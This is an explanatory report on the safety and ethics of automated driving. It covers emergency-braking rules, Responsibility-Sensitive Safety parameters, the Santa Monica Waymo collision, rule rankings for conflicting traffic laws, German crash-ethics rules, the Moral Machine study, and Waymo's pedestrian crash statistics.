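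On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to 1 September 2031 and the later one to 2032. Until it issues a final rule, 2029 remains the legal date, although the headline of its press release implies that the extension is already in force. The agency is taking comments for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and how testers check that a system detects its own malfunctions.

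NHTSA's administrator said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Carmakers call the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology and warn of erratic braking, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French. The complaints about false alarms on trucks suggest that the concern about braking is real, and a driver who has had several unexplained emergency stops may switch the system off if the car allows it. NHTSA once estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. By a crude calculation, a two-year delay would therefore mean about 700 more deaths, though fewer if makers fit better systems before they have to.

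Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, sees a contradiction in the delay because the same department is fast-tracking driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The government could answer that a robotaxi with several kinds of sensor may brake reliably where a cheap family car cannot, but it has no federal test for an ADS that would prove this.

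### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Emergency braking acts once a collision is near. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules meant to keep a car out of such situations. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a definition of careful driving precise enough for a computer to check. They accepted that no car can avoid every crash, since somebody else may drive into it, but RSS requires that a car never cause one.

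Its best-known rule covers following another vehicle. The car behind must keep at least this distance:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\text{acc}}\rho)^2}{2a_{\text{brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}} \right]_+$$

Here v<sub>r</sub> is the speed of the rear car and v<sub>f</sub> is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time ρ to respond and may accelerate at up to a<sub>acc</sub> before it does. It then brakes at a rate of at least a<sub>brake</sub>, while the front car may brake at up to a<sub>front</sub>. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

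The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before stopping, and the last gives the distance covered by the front car. If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the ordinary stopping distance, so the same calculation works for a pedestrian standing in the road.

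When the gap falls below the minimum, the car must brake at a rate of at least a<sub>brake</sub> once the response time has passed. If it does this and the assumptions hold, it cannot hit the car in front. This guarantee is mathematical and depends on accurate inputs. If the car has not detected a pedestrian, it will not calculate a safe distance to that person.

RSS handles hidden people through a separate rule, which tells the car to be careful where its view is limited. The car must allow for a road user who may come out of the hidden area at a reasonable speed. A simplified calculation (not the one in the Mobileye paper) shows what this involves. Suppose the side of the car passes at a distance w from a line of parked vehicles and a hidden person can move at speed p. The person needs w/p seconds to reach the car's path. If the car is close enough, it passes before they get there, and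 otherwise it must be able to stop. In the worst case, the car is just too far away to pass first, and it can still stop only if

$$v \le 2a\left(\frac{w}{p} - t\right)$$

With a gap of 1.5 metres, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car can travel at about 18 mph if a hidden person is assumed to be walking at 5 km/h. If the person is assumed to be jogging at 8 km/h, the car can travel at only between 5 and 6 mph.

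### The choice inside the parameters

This is the basis of the main ethical objection to RSS. Whoever sets the parameters decides how much risk pedestrians bear and how much delay passengers accept, but the formulas look neutral, and few passengers or pedestrians would recognise a change in a settings file as a moral decision. Someone who assumes that hidden people walk has decided that the car need not be ready for a running child. The following distance is just as sensitive to these settings. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph, and the rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds and could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared during that time. If the front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the rear car is required to brake at 4, the minimum gap is 24 metres. Raising the rear car's required braking to 6 metres per second squared reduces the gap to 14 metres.

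In 2022 the European Commission drafted a regulation for fully automated vehicles, with collision-avoidance tests that assumed pedestrians move at up to 5 km/h and cyclists at up to 15 km/h. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected in its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)* (2022) that these speeds were averages, so using them as maximums left out roughly the faster half of the population, including joggers. In one study, Dutch cyclists in towns averaged 17.3 km/h. Approval based on a 5 km/h test would not show whether a car could also stop for a runner.

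Defenders of RSS reasonably reply that every driver makes assumptions about what others might do, and most never state them, whereas a formula requires someone to write down a number. Regulators can then dispute the number, change it and apply it to every manufacturer. The Mobileye researchers thought regulators should set the constants. A neural network that has learned its following distance from recordings makes the same trade-off, but it has no single number that anyone could inspect.

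In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the minimum assumptions a driverless car's safety model must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. These include how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, how fast a pedestrian might move and who might emerge from a hidden area. The standard does not set values for these assumptions, so two companies could both follow it while assuming very different running speeds for a child.

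The reply therefore works only if the numbers become public and someone outside the company has the power to change them. The European Transport Safety Council argued similarly in 2022 that regulators should set acceptable safety levels and leave manufacturers to show that they meet them. Any set of values will still involve a trade-off, because a car that had to be ready for a sprinter behind every parked van could hardly use a residential street. Somebody has to decide which foreseeable behaviour the car may disregard, and the people who bear the risk have reason to want a say.

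### The Santa Monica collision

The collision of 23 January 2026 involved most of these problems. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and that it braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo does not show how it calculated that figure.

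By the company's figures, the car would not have hit her if it had been going about 1 mph slower and had braked just as hard over the same distance. From the formula for impact speed, 2as equals the difference between the squares of the initial and impact speeds, which is 17² − 6², or 253. A car braking that hard over that distance could therefore stop completely from any speed up to √253, or 15.9 mph.

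That conclusion assumes that both cars start braking at the same point on the road and slow at the same constant rate, and that the girl is in the same place when they reach her. Some of these simplifications are unfavourable to the slower car. Waymo gives the impact speed as "under" 6 mph, which raises the threshold a little, and a slower car also travels less distance before its brakes act. Rounding could shift the threshold either way, to between 15.4 and 16.4 mph if the true approach speed was between 16.5 and 17.5 mph. The impact speed is Waymo's own figure, as the NTSB did not give one in its preliminary report.

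At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car braked for about 3.6 metres and 0.7 seconds. If Waymo's modelled human driver brakes equally hard but makes contact at 14 mph, that driver must start braking about 0.3 seconds later. The benefit Waymo claims is therefore a reaction roughly 0.3 seconds faster, which is plausible for software and would have made the impact much less severe. But the same modelled driver would have stopped in time from just under 10 mph, so approaching more slowly can make up for a slower reaction.

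Waymo's comparison uses the same starting speed, 17 mph, for the human driver, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going slower. Braking alone therefore can't show whether the car was careful, and the NHTSA investigation also covers how closely the car kept to posted speed limits.

The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, and the car was well within it. A 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier on the car's route. At 15 mph, on the assumptions above, the car would have stopped about 40 centimetres short of the girl. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the school zone. The car was not necessarily speeding there, because gentle acceleration after the boundary could have brought it from 15 to 17 mph in time.

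Timing matters as well as distance. The girl came out of a queue on the car's left and the car hit her near its right headlight, so she had crossed most of its width. A car arriving a few tenths of a second later might have passed behind her. A faster car might also have passed before she reached its path, but nobody could plan on that, and hitting her at a higher speed would probably have injured her more seriously.

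Waymo has a fair case. The car was 8 mph under the limit, and the girl's injuries were minor. Police said she had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. If robotaxis slowed to 10 mph beside every stopped car, the service would be close to useless, and other drivers would start overtaking them, which is also risky.

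But the street that morning had more signs of danger than an ordinary line of parked cars. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. NHTSA's opening summary describes the SUV that hid the girl as double-parked, but the NTSB, working from video, puts it in a queue of five vehicles at the stop sign. The NTSB's account makes the danger easier to foresee, because parents queuing outside a school at 8:30 a.m. are quite likely to let their children out. A rule for driving cautiously when the view is blocked would be of little use if its assumptions stayed the same in a place like that. Waymo's account of the crash does not mention what assumptions its car used about people hidden by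 the queue.

NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones, how they detect and classify children and groups of children, and how often each car has driven through a school zone. It also requested video alongside renderings of the car's planned path and the paths it predicted for others. These would help show whether the software failed to predict that a child might appear, or predicted it and kept the car's speed unchanged. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions but omits the answers. The NTSB's preliminary report of 3 March 2026 left the probable cause open, and neither agency had announced a conclusion by the end of November.

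## Which rule gives way when driving rules conflict

A cyclist is riding at 18 km/h along the right-hand side of a lane 3.3 metres wide, and a driverless car comes up behind at twice that speed. For the next 400 metres, a solid line that traffic may not cross separates the lane from oncoming vehicles. The cyclist takes up the outer 0.9 metres of the lane and the car is 1.9 metres wide, so if the car stays in the lane, it will pass half a metre from the cyclist. To leave a gap of 1.5 metres, it has to go a metre over the line. It could also follow the cyclist until the line ends, which would delay its passengers by about 40 seconds.

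Many human drivers behind a cyclist travelling at 11 mph would check that nothing was coming and cross a solid white line to pass. Britain's Highway Code allows this when the road is clear, but only if the cyclist is travelling at 10 mph or less. Engineers have to decide beforehand which rule should give way when an automated driving system (ADS) faces such a case.

### Ranking the rules

One method is to put the rules in order of priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how they did this for driverless cars at nuTonomy, which belonged to the car-parts maker Aptiv. Their rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a formula that scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations.

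The scores matter because the car will sometimes have to break a rule and should then break it as little as possible. If a speeding rule scores only 0 or 1, slowing down after exceeding the limit does not improve the score, but it does if the rule scores the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, the researchers suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car keeps braking even when it can no longer avoid the impact.

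Suppose x and y are two possible outcomes and r(x) is the score of x under rule r. Outcome x is at least as good as y if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a higher rule } r' \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In other words, x may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. The cyclist case needs three rules, and each option scores as follows.

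| Option | Clearance (metres short of 1.5) | Solid line (metres over it) | Progress (seconds lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass within the lane | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Follow the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Suppose engineers rank keeping clear of the cyclist first, not crossing the line second and making progress third. The clearance rule eliminates passing within the lane, and the line rule eliminates crossing it, so the car follows the cyclist. If they move progress above the line rule, the progress rule eliminates following, and the car crosses the line to pass. If they put the line rule first, progress second and clearance last, the car passes within the lane, half a metre from the cyclist.

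The ranking that seems most cautious puts lane-keeping above avoiding delay, so the car never crosses the line to overtake, however long it is delayed. In their example with a stationary obstacle, Censi and colleagues avoid this by ranking a rule against being blocked above both clearance and lane-keeping. In their planning tests, the car then went round a stationary vehicle. It stayed in its lane and passed close by when lane-keeping ranked above clearance, and crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when the order was reversed. This approach is harder to apply to a moving cyclist, because a car following one at 18 km/h is slow but not blocked.

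German law is stricter on driverless cars. Parliament added rules for them in 2021 to the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the road traffic act. If a car can continue only by breaking traffic law, the act requires it to put itself in a minimal risk condition, meaning a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The car may then propose a manoeuvre for a human technical supervisor to approve. A van parked beside a solid line could trigger this procedure, but the cyclist would not, because the car can legally keep following.

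Rankings can also take blame into account. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. They limited its braking to 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a crash. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and it would hit the vehicle there at a lower speed. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. That ranking, which the researchers say fully captures Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, put the car in a better legal position but made the impact harder. This may be justified, since a driver who keeps to the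 correct lane is easier for others to predict, but it might surprise passengers.

The nuTonomy rulebooks contained about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups, including "do not scare farm animals". A rulebook may leave some pairs of rules unranked, so a regulator can set a few priorities for a whole country and leave the rest to manufacturers. The researchers thought that engineers should not choose the priorities on safety and liability. But developers have to settle every remaining question before the planner can use the rulebook, so the company decides whatever the regulator leaves open.

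### When every option may harm somebody

In the cyclist case, at least one option is safe for everyone. Germany has gone further than most countries in setting rules for cases where no option is safe for everyone. In June 2017, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published twenty rules at the request of the country's transport minister. Its fourteen members, who included philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers, spent ten months on the work, according to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with one of the members, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge.

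The commission gave human life priority over animals and property, so a car should wreck a parked motorcycle if that spares a pedestrian. It prohibited any choice between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also held that nobody can standardise a real choice between one life and another in advance. A court may find that a driver who killed one person to save several acted unlawfully but was not culpable, but it decides this after the event, knowing the circumstances. The commission did not think a programmer could turn such judgments into general instructions.

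The members found it harder to decide whether the number of victims should matter. They prohibited offsetting victims against one another, yet accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. One argument for such programming is that nobody knows beforehand who will be in the larger group. If it lowers the risk for every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest, including those it later harms. But the commission insisted that the individual is "sacrosanct" and has no duty to sacrifice his or her life for others. The members openly disagreed about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the car can save only some of them.

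Parliament adopted the points on which agreement was easy.

| The commission's position in 2017 | In the road traffic act since 2021? |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm, and reduce what cannot be avoided | Yes |
| Protect human life before other interests | Yes |
| Make no choice by personal features | Yes |
| Do not offset victims against one another | No |
| Programming to reduce the number of injured may be justifiable | No |
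| Do not sacrifice people who had no part in creating the risk | No |

A German manufacturer therefore has no explicit instruction on whether a car should steer away from three people towards one. As worded, the ban on personal features applies only when a danger to human life is unavoidable and the car can only choose whom to endanger. It does not stop a car from driving more slowly past a school because the people there are children.

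A decree followed in 2022, after a Mercedes representative had reportedly said that the company's cars would put their occupants first. Under the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), as first issued, a car that can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's must not rank those people's protection below that of its occupants. The EU's regulation of the same year on fully automated vehicles contains a similar provision and the same ban on using personal features. It adds that the strategy for avoiding collisions should take account of how vulnerable the road users are. This does not contradict the ban, because riding a bicycle makes a person easier to injure but is not a personal feature like age.

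### The Moral Machine

The German commission relied on experts, but Edmond Awad and his colleagues asked the public through a website called the Moral Machine. In each dilemma, a driverless car with failed brakes could stay on course or swerve, and it would kill somebody either way. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, for thirteen dilemmas in a session. The site varied nine features, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were human, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Because it combined these features at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that visitors would spare a character.

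"The Moral Machine experiment", published in *Nature* in 2018, reported almost 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare, made by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants also tended to spare people who were crossing legally and people of higher status. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia.

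These answers have serious weaknesses as guidance for engineers. The visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young, male and well educated. The dilemmas specified who would die and which pedestrian was a doctor, but no car has such certain information. The format also forced visitors to favour one group over another. In a study published in 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered people the option of treating everyone equally, and most took it. Even a perfect poll would establish only what people prefer, and a majority preference for saving executives over homeless people would not make it right to build cars that did the same.

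The experimenters had partly anticipated this last objection. They argued that governments should know where resistance will come from, because rules that ethicists agree on will be useless if the public rejects them and refuses to use the cars. They did not claim that governments should obey the results. Their example was the German ban on choosing whom to spare by age. A government may well be right to adopt the ban, but it will have to explain it and should expect outrage when a car spares an adult and kills a child. This is a fair defence of collecting the data, but it gives engineers no reason to program the preferences into a car, and the German and EU rules forbid programming in the preference about age.

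### Dividing up risk in ordinary traffic

In real traffic, a car rarely faces a choice between two certain deaths. It chooses between paths on which several kinds of collision are all very unlikely. Planning software can compare these paths by expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. If collision j has probability p<sub>j</sub> and would do harm s<sub>ij</sub> to person i, that person's risk and the total risk are

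$$R_i = \sum_j p_j\, s_{ij}, \qquad R_{\text{total}} = \sum_i R_i$$

Suppose a robotaxi with one passenger is passing a cyclist on its right while a van approaches on its left. The lane is wide enough this time, and the software only has to choose where in the lane to drive. The figures below are invented. Harm is on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 for a cyclist hit by the car and 20 for each person in a collision between the car and the van. Risks are in points per million passes.

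| | Middle of the lane | 20 cm nearer the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting the cyclist | 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| Chance of hitting the van | 4 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Cyclist's risk | 50 | 100 |
| Passenger's risk | 80 | 20 |
| Van driver's risk | 80 | 20 |
| Total risk | 210 | 140 |

Moving towards the cyclist cuts the total risk by a third but doubles the risk to the cyclist, who gains nothing. A planner that minimises total risk will always make this move. Engineers could give the cyclist's risk more weight, but with these figures they would have to multiply it by more than 2.4 to keep the car in the middle. With a multiplier of 2, a company could say in its ethics statement that it gives cyclists extra weight, but the car would still move towards the cyclist.

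The German rule on occupants would probably not apply, because it concerns emergencies in which lives are at stake on both sides, and this is an uneventful pass. Britain's draft principle against a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users fits better, although somebody would have to decide whether a doubling from one in a million is disproportionate. The car could also drop back, let the van go by and then pass the cyclist with plenty of room, an option missing from the table. That would lower everybody's risk and take only a few seconds longer, but a planner will choose it only if its engineers have not set the penalty for delay too high.

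### Algorithms that try to be fair

In 2023 Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published a planning algorithm designed to distribute risk fairly. It scores each possible path on four ethical principles: reducing the total risk, giving priority to the person who is worst off, treating people equally, and considering who is responsible for the danger. It also screens out paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. Engineers set the weight of each principle, and the car takes the path with the best combined score.

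Lukas Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo replied in the same year that the algorithm took some of the principles out of context and that in certain situations they directly oppose one another. In the lane example, reducing the total risk favours moving towards the cyclist, which gives 140 points against 210 for the middle of the lane. Priority for the worst off favours the middle, where nobody's risk exceeds 80, whereas the cyclist's would otherwise be 100. Equal treatment also favours the middle, because the three risks are closer together there. The weights determine which principle prevails, so somebody still has to rank the four principles, much as they would the rules in a rulebook. The same is true of most moral thinking, and critics can at least dispute weights that are explicit. But a cyclist can learn very little about how close the car will come from the phrase "in line with four ethical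 principles".

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) also object that the 2023 algorithm estimates risk only from the car's point of view. Two road users can face different risks from the same encounter. A collision between a car and a truck, for example, is worse for the people in the car. Road users can also have different information. A car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may have accurately measured the gap as safe, while the other driver doesn't know the car is there and could do something dangerous.

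One planner can minimise the risk to the car (egoistic), the risk to others (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective), while still trying to make progress. It was tested in 683 simulated scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions and the rest were merges and recorded motorway traffic. Compared with egoistic planning, collective planning raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. It also reduced the distance the car covered at the T-junctions, by about 1% at most. Altruistic planning did worst overall, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than collective planning did.

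The car's behaviour also depended on how well the planner assumed other drivers could predict it. In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the planner assumed they had a good idea of what it would do, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when the planner assumed they were less sure.

These results are encouraging, but the simulations were simple in important ways. The other vehicles did not react to the car. Nobody yet has a good model of what other road users expect a car to do, so the researchers set that uncertainty by hand at three levels. They also judged overall risk partly by the quantity that the collective planner minimises, which gives that planner an advantage. More importantly, collective planning minimises the average risk across everyone, which does not guarantee that each person gets a fair share of it. In the lane example, the average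 would fall when the car moved nearer the cyclist, just as the total does.

### Do crash dilemmas distract from everyday risk?

Many ethicists and engineers think that dilemmas like those on the Moral Machine have taken attention away from these ordinary choices. Earlier versions were meant to explore moral and legal questions, not to decide how to program large numbers of cars. Philippa Foot introduced the runaway tram in 1967, in an article about abortion, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later used variants to ask why people judge very similar cases differently. In 1915, the German jurist Josef Kohler described a driver who cannot stop and can only steer towards one person or another. He asked whether a court should punish the driver, and answered that it certainly should not.

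The dilemmas also leave out most of a planner's options. They begin after the brakes have failed, so the visitor cannot slow down earlier. In the Santa Monica collision, the choice that mattered was how fast to drive past a queue of cars outside a school, and ranking victims would not have helped. Everyday choices also add up. With the invented figures above, a fleet that passes 100,000 cyclists a day would hit one more of them every ten days if it drove 20 centimetres closer, yet no single pass would look like a dilemma or seem wrong to someone reviewing it on video.

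Defenders of the dilemmas reply that rare events become likely when a fleet drives enough miles, and that a company can decide in advance what a human driver does by reflex. If no law covers the choice, the manufacturer makes it, or the outcome depends on how the car's software happens to weight different penalties. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the Moral Machine, also argued in 2019 that a dilemma simplifies the everyday problem. They compared it with bull bars, the rigid metal frames on the front of some off-road vehicles. Nobody who fits one chooses to kill a particular pedestrian, but over many crashes the bars protect occupants and kill pedestrians, so European regulators restricted them. A car that habitually drives a little closer to cyclists shifts risk in the same way.

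The bull-bar argument is the best one for the dilemmas, but it partly concedes the critics' point. Bull bars became a matter for regulation because of evidence about who was getting hurt, and a website about failed brakes cannot supply that evidence for driverless cars. Dilemmas still help show what a set of weights implies. If an engineer discovers in simulation that a planner would hit a cyclist to spare its passenger mild whiplash, the engineer has learned something about how the planner will behave on every ordinary trip, because it uses the same weights there. A short legal rule for emergencies, like Germany's, is also worth having, if only to rule out the worst choices. But regulators who want to protect cyclists would probably achieve more by asking companies how much room their cars leave, at what speed, and how heavily they weigh a minute of delay.

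## What crash records show about pedestrian safety

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo counts seven crashes in those miles that injured a pedestrian. It estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same places, which makes Waymo's count 93% lower. The company did this analysis itself, using methods its researchers had published in peer-reviewed journals.

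A crash counts if anyone involved reports an injury, however minor and whoever was at fault, so a grazed knee counts the same as a broken spine. Waymo's page gives no confidence interval for pedestrians. If these crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, a count of seven gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 14.4 for the true average. Compared with the human figure of 93, that is a reduction of between 84% and 97%, although this treats the human figure as exact, which it is not.

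*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. It found a statistically significant reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians, which Waymo put at 92%. The result has barely changed since then, while the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

### How the human benchmark is built

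The human crash rates come from police records and mileage data in the counties where Waymo operates, restricted to passenger vehicles and the types of road its cars use. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so the comparison depends heavily on the city. Waymo's San Francisco cars have 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than local drivers, but only 66% fewer than Phoenix drivers.

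Waymo also weights the benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which is reasonable because busy districts have more crashes per mile, but this makes the benchmark less stable. Waymo gave the San Francisco figure as 7.25 in the previous edition, which ran to March 2026.

The benchmark leaves out freeways. Few people walk on them, so including freeway miles would lower the human rate of hitting pedestrians and make the robotaxis look worse by comparison. Because freeways are left out, the 93% figure can't be used to defend Waymo's driving on them.

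Human and robotaxi crashes are also reported differently. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, whereas robotaxi companies must report theirs, so Waymo raises the human count to compensate. That correction may be too large for pedestrian crashes, because it is a national average for all injury crashes and drivers who hit a pedestrian may be more likely than most to call the police. Without the correction, expected crashes would fall from 93 to about 63, and the reduction would be 89%, or 77% if the robotaxi count were 14.4 instead of seven.

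Some critics object to using the average driver as the standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard, and the UN rules also set a higher standard than average driving. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Still, to match Waymo's figure, a careful driver would have to injure pedestrians only about a thirteenth as often as the average driver.

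### An outside check

The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The team read the operators' crash descriptions from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas.

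| Area | Waymo: crashes with any injury, to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All areas studied | 82% lower | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| Austin | 84% lower | 4% higher |

The Austin result in the last column covers too few miles to show much. Collision Repair Mag reports that it is based on about 555,000 miles, over which a human driver would have had about two crashes at the study's overall rate.

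The two analyses give different results for San Francisco. They cover different years, weight the city differently and use different thresholds for counting crashes, since a police-reportable crash need not injure anyone. The difference in thresholds probably accounts for part of the gap. For injury crashes alone, across all four cities, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

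This is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes, but the IIHS researchers did not have independent data. Waymo supplied the mileage, and the operators wrote the crash descriptions. Waymo also lists the institute's chief research officer among its "Safety Research Partners". IIHS's headline results don't separate out pedestrians, so they support the 93% figure only indirectly.

### The Standing General Order

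The crash descriptions exist because NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies since 2021 to report crashes involving an automated driving system (ADS). Until an amendment took effect in 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive.

IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, and 10 involving Zoox, but nobody can calculate a crash rate from these counts without knowing how many miles the cars drove. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), obtained some of Cruise's mileage from a California regulator, but it covered only about 750,000 driverless miles. By Waymo's benchmark, an average human driver injures a pedestrian about once in 2.9 million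 miles, so Cruise's record over that distance is almost no evidence of how safe its cars were for pedestrians.

Even less data is available on Tesla. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), a Vietnamese news report on federal data released in November 2026, lists eight crashes of the company's two-seat Cybercab. Four happened in driverless service in Austin, all below 5 mph and without injury. The other four involved test cars with a supervising driver, and Tesla withheld descriptions of those crashes as confidential business information.

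Raw crash counts can also mislead when mileage changes. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, but its fleet there was growing quickly. Of the 186 crashes reported in 2026 up to early October, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compares the kinds of crash that automated and human-driven cars have, which doesn't require mileage data. In the more serious rear-end collisions, automated cars struck another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were struck, while human-driven cars did both equally often. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of the total for automated cars than for human drivers. These comparisons include every operator, but they cannot show whether any of them crashes more or less often than human drivers do.

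Jang also found that 52% of the driverless cars in the crashes were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which explains about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that hurt someone. Empty cars should have little effect on the pedestrian figures, because pedestrians are outside the car.

Operators' descriptions of crashes may be unreliable. In 26 crashes, the position of the damage indicated that the automated car had struck the other party, but a language model's reading of the descriptions matched this in only seven. In at least 18 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, the description did not mention the injury.

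News reports also cause confusion by calling several kinds of car "self-driving". On 22 October 2026, a Tesla travelling at about 70 mph killed a man crossing a freeway in Vallejo, California. The driver told police the car was in full self-driving mode, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026). Tesla's system for private owners requires the driver to watch the road, so this crash should not be counted as a robotaxi crash.

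### Two crashes in which another car struck first

According to Waymo's account in ABC7's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), a car hit a woman pushing a cart across Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles at 5:44 a.m. on 26 July 2026, then swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo. Police were still investigating the cause. Waymo's federal report, summarised in The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, records that the Waymo's automated driving system was engaged and that a pedestrian was seriously injured. To someone filtering the federal data for those two facts, the crash would look like a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian.

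In Dallas on 7 August, an SUV hit a man who was outside a crosswalk and threw him into an oncoming Waymo robotaxi, and he died, according to the police account in Ardary (2026), *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*.

A crash report shows that a vehicle was involved and how badly people were hurt. Fault is a legal question that takes evidence such as video, speeds and witness accounts to answer. Waymo's crash figures and the human benchmark it compares them with both include crashes regardless of fault, which is the fairer method. If Waymo excluded crashes that other people caused, it would have to exclude them from the human figures too, which is difficult to do with police databases.

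A car that is not at fault in a crash may still have driven badly. In Denver in August, a driver rear-ended a Waymo that the company said was yielding to a pedestrian, and police cited the driver for following too closely (Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). The citation doesn't show whether the Waymo braked harder than it needed to. There is little sign of this problem across the fleet, since Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended cars with human drivers.

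### Why the record cannot yet settle deaths

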